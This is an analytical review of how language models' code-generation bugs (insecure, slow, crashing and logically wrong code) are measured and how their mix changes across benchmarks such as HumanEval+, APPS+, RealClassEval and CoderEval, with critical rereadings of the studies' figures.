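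Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers on CWEval's 119 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code in 94% of attempts, but 28% of its programs worked but were insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share was 13%. An ordinary bug study would have counted all these insecure programs as correct. All the tasks involve security-sensitive operations, so these rates of insecure code, like those of Pearce and colleagues, are probably higher than in everyday code.

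For most models, nearly all the working programs for log-entry tasks had the weakness described above. Other weaknesses depended on the programming language. In tasks about checking digital signatures, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library does not decode a signed token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so a model has little chance to omit it. Researchers who tested only Python might conclude that models rarely make this mistake.

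Several newer benchmarks also combine the two kinds of test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, lists SecRepoBench, with 318 tasks in C and C++, and SusVibes, with 186 in Python.

### Slow code

Slow code also usually passes, unless the tests combine large inputs with a time limit, as contest problems often do. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, raters judged that about 5% of the hallucinations they found made code less efficient, but they read the code without measuring its running time.

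A speed benchmark runs each correct answer and compares its running time with a reference solution's. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites results from one such benchmark, EffiBench, in which GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as human solutions. Models with lower pass rates often scored better on efficiency because they solved only the simpler problems. A fair comparison of speed therefore needs tasks that all the models have solved.

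*PerfCodeBench* (2026) points out that most speed benchmarks use isolated algorithm problems. Its own tasks involve optimising systems code in several languages, where a model's code can be slow for reasons other than a poor algorithm. Experts' solutions serve as references.

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) cites a common recommendation to run each program at least 30 times to measure its speed reliably. It also suggests comparing a benchmark's standard solution with the faster version supplied for the same task. If their running times don't differ reliably, the task may not show whether a model's code is fast or slow.

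Even with accurate measurements, researchers must choose how slow a program can be before it counts as having a performance bug, because prompts rarely include a speed requirement. A program that takes twice as long as the reference solution has a bug if the limit is 1.5 times the reference's running time, but not if the limit is three times.

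## The same models on different benchmarks

If one study reports mostly crashes and another mostly wrong outputs, the difference may come from the benchmarks, the models or the labelling rules. Some researchers have therefore run the same models on several benchmarks and labelled all the failures in the same way. The mix of bugs still differs between benchmarks, sometimes greatly, but the benchmarks usually differ in prompts, tests and difficulty as well.

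### HumanEval+, MBPP+ and APPS+

Dou and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3) and four open ones (StarCoder-2, DeepSeek-Coder, Llama 3 and Phi-3). They used HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 600 tasks from APPS+ (a cleaned version of APPS), 200 from each of its three difficulty levels. Every model received the same prompt template and wrote one answer per task, with almost no randomness in its output.

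A script sorted the failures by Python's output. It checked for syntax bugs first, then runtime bugs, then functional bugs, and assigned the first category that applied. It therefore never labeled a program that crashed as having a functional bug, even if the program's logic was also wrong. Experts then assigned more specific labels.

The researchers report 5,072 bugs. The pass rates they report imply only about 4,300 failed answers on the three benchmarks, or 4,900 with the 140 extra tasks described below, so they may have counted some answers more than once.

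They conclude that the proportion of functional bugs rises as benchmarks become more complex. But their percentages are shares of all tasks, including those the model solved. On HumanEval+, GPT-4 had functional bugs in 13.4% of tasks and failed 14.6% in total, so functional bugs made up 92% of its failures (13.4/14.6). On APPS+, they made up 81% (39.3/48.5). The table shows both shares for each model.

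| Functional bugs | HumanEval+, share of tasks | APPS+, share of tasks | HumanEval+, share of failures | APPS+, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.4% | 39.3% | 92% | 81% |
| Claude 3 | 19.5% | 45.7% | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.7% | 54.8% | 59% | 78% |
| Phi-3 | 31.1% | 69.2% | 94% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 31.1% | 60.7% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 34.1% | 58.3% | 71% | 74% |
| StarCoder-2 | 29.3% | 37.3% | 76% | 46% |

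Every model produces functional bugs on a larger share of tasks in APPS+, but the share of failures that are functional bugs falls for four models and rises for three. Without StarCoder-2, the combined share of failures for the other six is almost the same on both benchmarks, at 78% and 77%. The models produced more functional bugs on APPS+ mainly because they produced more failures of every kind.

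GPT-4's drop from 92% to 81% may be due to chance, because it failed only 24 HumanEval+ tasks. GPT-3.5's rise is more reliable, since it failed 58 tasks on HumanEval+ and about 420 on APPS+.

Some of the differences come from the prompts. Llama 3 made import errors in 10.4% of HumanEval+ tasks but only 0.8% of MBPP+ tasks. The researchers had left library imports out of the prompts, and the first line of some HumanEval functions uses type names such as `List` that Python does not recognise without an import. Including the imports might have prevented most of these errors.

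StarCoder-2 is the exception on APPS+ because of a single habit. In 37.7% of the tasks, it wrote a function that took the wrong arguments, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Contest problems often give the number of items before the items themselves, as in this input:

```
5
WEEWW
```

In the printed example of this mistake, the test passes the length of a text and then the text, but the function accepts only the text, presumably because a program can work out the length itself. The function therefore crashes before its algorithm runs. HumanEval+ gives the function's first line, which makes this mistake unlikely, and StarCoder-2 never made the mistake on that benchmark. APPS+ made it possible, but only one of the seven models was prone to it. The crashes may also have hidden many wrong algorithms, since the script checks for runtime bugs first.

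### Missed edge cases and other logic errors

The most common type of functional bug was "misunderstanding and logic error", which the researchers divided into six subtypes. Missed edge cases made up 54.4% of these errors on HumanEval+ and 30.1% on MBPP+. On APPS+, 69.1% belonged to a subtype called "residual logic misunderstanding".

These percentages are shares of logic errors only. Logic errors caused about 76% of all failures on HumanEval+ and 55% on MBPP+, so missed edge cases caused roughly 41% and 17% of all failures. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because HumanEval+ has several times as many tests per task as MBPP+, and many of the added tests use unusual inputs.

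MBPP+ also had far more hallucinations, the researchers' term for plausible code that has little to do with the task. They account for about 20% of the failures on MBPP+ and 1% on HumanEval+. MBPP+ prompts average 49 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 131 for HumanEval+, so a model has less information to correct a wrong first guess.

The 69.1% on APPS+ gives limited information because the subtype is so broad. It includes every misunderstanding that fits none of the other five subtypes, as well as cases in which the model understood the problem but could not turn that into working logic. Failing to find an algorithm, which is the typical difficulty of contest problems, would therefore count as "misunderstanding".

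The detailed labels are also less reliable than the three main categories. GPT-4 suggested possible causes of functional bugs to the experts. In a test on 100 wrong answers, experts without GPT-4 chose the correct detailed label in 91.7% of cases, compared with 84.4% for those who had its suggestions. Dou and colleagues say that the help improved accuracy, but these figures show the opposite.

### 140 functions from new repositories

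To see whether models make the same mistakes in real projects, Dou and colleagues collected functions from GitHub repositories created in early 2024. They removed functions that depended on a project's private code or resembled code in public training collections. Experts wrote a description and an average of 4.9 tests for each of the remaining 140 functions.

Runtime bugs were much more common here. Several models had similar pass rates on APPS+, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason.

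| | Pass rate, APPS+ | Pass rate, 140 functions | Runtime bugs, share of APPS+ failures | Runtime bugs, share of failures on the 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.5% | 44.3% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude 3 | 43.2% | 45.7% | 14% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 34.3% | 14% | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 22.9% | 21% | 49% |

Claude 3 is the clearest case. It passed a slightly larger share of the new tasks, but the share of runtime bugs among its failures tripled, from 46 of 341 to 31 of 76. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance.

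Many of the crashes involved arguments of the wrong type or shape. Real projects use more complicated data than the older benchmarks, such as tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. In one example, the generated code reads the size of an array's second dimension:

```python
mask = np.arange(max_seq_len)[None, :] < tokens.shape[1]
```

If `tokens` is a one-dimensional array, the program crashes because there is no second dimension. HumanEval+ has no such arrays, so a model cannot make this mistake there.

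The tests may also have made crashes look more common. There were only about five per function, and they probably missed more wrong results than crashes.

Missed edge cases made up 53.2% of logic errors on the new tasks, nearly the same as on HumanEval+, and the researchers describe the two distributions as similar. But logic errors caused only about 38% of the failures on the new tasks, so missed edge cases caused about 20% of all failures there, half the share on HumanEval+.

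### Classes written for a benchmark and classes from real projects

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* compares the 100 handwritten classes in ClassEval with RealClassEval, a set of 400 classes from open-source Python projects. Half of the real classes come from an older collection that the models had probably seen in training, and half from repositories created after March 2025. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

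The models passed an average of 84–89% of tests on ClassEval and 25–34% on the real classes. These figures are not pass@1 scores. The types of error also differed.

| Share of errors | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

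The researchers conclude that ClassEval mainly tests logic, while real code requires an understanding of objects and types. But models did not necessarily make fewer logic mistakes on the real classes. The midpoints of the score ranges imply that about 14% of tests failed on ClassEval and 71% on the real classes. By this rough estimate, AssertionErrors occurred in 10% of all tests on ClassEval, 4% on the older real classes and 12% on the newer ones. A test that crashes with an AttributeError never reaches its assertion, so the crashes may hide further wrong results.

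The errors are also counted per failed test, so a single missing field can make every test of a class fail and add many AttributeErrors to the total.

The method of generating the tests matters even more. The researchers used Pynguin, a program that searches for tests that run as many branches of existing code as possible. Its tests reached 93.2% branch coverage on ClassEval and 58.7% on the real classes. Because Pynguin works from the original code, its tests can check details that were not in the prompt.

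The prompt contained only a skeleton of the class, with the first lines and docstrings of the class and its methods. It left out the rest of the project and the code inside the methods, including the constructor. The following example, invented for illustration, shows why this could cause AttributeErrors:

```python
# What the model sees
class Timer:
    def __init__(self, seconds):
        pass

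# The original constructor
    def __init__(self, seconds):
        self.remaining = seconds

# The model's constructor
    def __init__(self, seconds):
        self.duration = seconds
```

Both versions could work equally well in a program that uses only the timer's methods. But if a generated test reads `timer.remaining`, the model's class fails with an AttributeError. ClassEval's own skeletons include the constructor, which gives the model the field names.

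Nobody has measured how many of the AttributeErrors have this cause, but some of the study's other results are consistent with it. Removing every docstring lowered the scores by at most about 3 percentage points, which would be surprising if the tests mainly checked whether a class behaved as described. In another experiment, the researchers added two similar classes from the older half of the benchmark to prompts with incomplete docstrings. For the three models whose error mix changed significantly, this reduced the number of AttributeErrors only from 639 to 579. Classes from other projects would not normally reveal the missing field names.

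The researchers tested some other explanations for the lower scores on real classes. The gap shrank only slightly when they adjusted for branch coverage, and it was nearly as large for classes with few links to other code. Missing links to the project and weaker coverage don't seem to explain most of the gap. But the researchers ran these checks on the scores, not the types of error, and even a class with no links to other code can have fields that the prompt doesn't name. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the difficulty of writing a class from the effect of missing project context.

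Their explanation for the NameErrors is doubtful for a similar reason. They suggest that surrounding project code helped models use the right names in real classes, but the prompts contained no such code.

The models' results differ much more between ClassEval and RealClassEval than between the older and newer real classes. This is good evidence that models fail differently when they have to recreate a class from a real project without seeing the rest of the project. The evidence that they misunderstand objects is weaker, because a programmer given the same prompt could not have known the field names either.

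### Formatting mistakes in CoderEval

Another November 2024 version of the study by Chen, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 on HumanEval-X, the manual translation of HumanEval, and on 169 tasks from CoderEval. Both sets included Python and Java. The researchers discarded answers that did not compile or crashed, and sorted the mistakes in the rest into seven categories. The table combines the results for both models and both languages.

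| | HumanEval-X | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes counted | 189 | 116 |
| Code unrelated to a correct approach | 89 (47%) | 26 (22%) |
| Wrong or missing condition | 64 (34%) | 41 (35%) |
| Small error in output format | 7 (4%) | 32 (28%) |
| Misused library function | 4 (2%) | 12 (10%) |
| Other | 25 (13%) | 5 (4%) |

Wrong conditions made up almost the same share of mistakes on both benchmarks, and were slightly more common per task on CoderEval. The researchers write that they were more common on HumanEval-X, which is true of the counts, but HumanEval-X has 328 tasks, nearly twice as many as CoderEval.

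The difference in output format is much clearer. In one example, a function that should remove the first part of a file path leaves an extra slash at the start. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that functions in real projects have to return data in the exact form other parts of the project need.

Most of these formatting mistakes were in Python. They made up 27 of the 68 Python mistakes on CoderEval, but only 5 of the 48 Java mistakes. Java's compiler rejects a return value of the wrong type, so the researchers would have discarded such answers. GPT-4 made 13 of the 27 Python formatting mistakes and Gemini made 14. Many of these may have been on the same tasks, so the evidence may come from fewer than 20 distinct tasks.

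The researchers also identified mistakes differently on each benchmark. On HumanEval-X, they could usually compare a wrong answer with an automatically repaired version. The repair tool fixed only 12% of the CoderEval answers, so there they compared answers with the project's original function instead. This difference matters more for telling a wrong condition from an entirely wrong approach than for spotting an extra slash.

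### Tasks that every model failed

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on HumanEval, 378 MBPP tasks, 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems and BigCodeBench-Hard, the 148 hardest library tasks in BigCodeBench. They examined the 114 tasks that all six models failed. Only three of these came from HumanEval and MBPP, so the useful comparison is between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard. A task could show more than one pattern.

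| Pattern | LiveCodeBench (35 tasks) | BigCodeBench-Hard (76 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 31 (89%) | 35 (46%) |
| Problem mistaken for a different kind | 20 (57%) | 24 (32%) |
| Wrong format | 10 (29%) | 32 (42%) |
| Missed edge case | 1 (3%) | 27 (36%) |

LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard seem to be hard for different reasons. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the reference solution was long or had many branches. The researchers found no significant link of this kind on BigCodeBench-Hard, where many failures came from vague prompts combined with strict tests. In one task, a program had to go through the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it skipped two special addresses, as programmers usually do, while Llama 3.3 followed the prompt literally and passed.

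The 36% for missed edge cases may therefore include reasonable decisions that a test rejected. In another task, all the models converted only the files directly inside a folder, but one test required converting the files in its subfolders too. A task that every model fails is also more likely to be faulty, so typical failures on the two benchmarks may differ.

### What changes along with the tasks

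Every comparison here changes something other than the tasks. The table lists the main things that stayed the same and those that changed. The last study in the table, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), instead uses the same contest problems in four programming languages.

| Study | The same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Models, prompt template, labelling rules | Difficulty, detail in the prompts, number of tests |
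| *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* | Models, prompt template, test generator | Test coverage, links to other code, probably visible fields |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | Models, languages, mistake categories | Difficulty, tests, code used for comparison |
| Sharifloo and colleagues | Models, one answer per task, failure patterns | Difficulty, clarity of prompts, strictness of tests |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Models, problems | Programming language |

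Nogueira and colleagues collected seven models' answers that either failed to compile or crashed, 86,726 in total. Compile errors made up 46% of these answers in Java, 57% in C, 64% in C++ and 68% in Rust, which has especially strict rules. The language alone can thus change the share of compile errors relative to crashes by more than 20 percentage points. The percentages exclude wrong outputs and timeouts and include some second and third attempts at the same problem, so they are not shares of all first-attempt failures.

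A benchmark's difficulty depends on the model, which makes it hard to hold constant. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, small versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had almost equal pass rates on HumanEval+ (70.1% and 71.3%) and MBPP+ (66.1% and 65.9%), but on BigCodeBench DeepSeek-Coder passed 20.6% and Qwen2.5-Coder 8.2%. Two benchmarks that are equally hard for one model may differ in difficulty for another, so researchers need to match pass rates separately for each model, as in the Claude 3 comparison above.

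Changing the benchmark can also make some errors more common and others rarer, which greater difficulty alone would not explain. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) shows this for a related task, predicting what a program will do instead of writing one. On ordinary inputs, failures to follow the program's logic rose from 5 on HumanEval+ to 31 on LiveCodeBench. Across ordinary and unusual inputs, misjudgments of built-in functions fell from 17–28 to 4–6. The kind of program probably matters here, but these are counts, so they also depend on how many programs the models had to predict.

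The effect of the tests would be the easiest to isolate. Researchers could run the same answers on both HumanEval and HumanEval+ and label the failures. For RealClassEval, they could add the constructors to the prompts and count the remaining AttributeErrors.

*PolyCodeEval* (2026) could help researchers study bugs caused by missing project context. It covers functions, files and whole repositories in several languages. It runs GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agents, which can inspect the repository before they edit a file, and also without agent software, where they write the whole file from the prompt alone. If researchers labelled the failures from both set-ups, they could see which bugs disappear when a model can look up the names and data formats it needs, although some bugs might disappear because of the agents' tools and extra steps instead.
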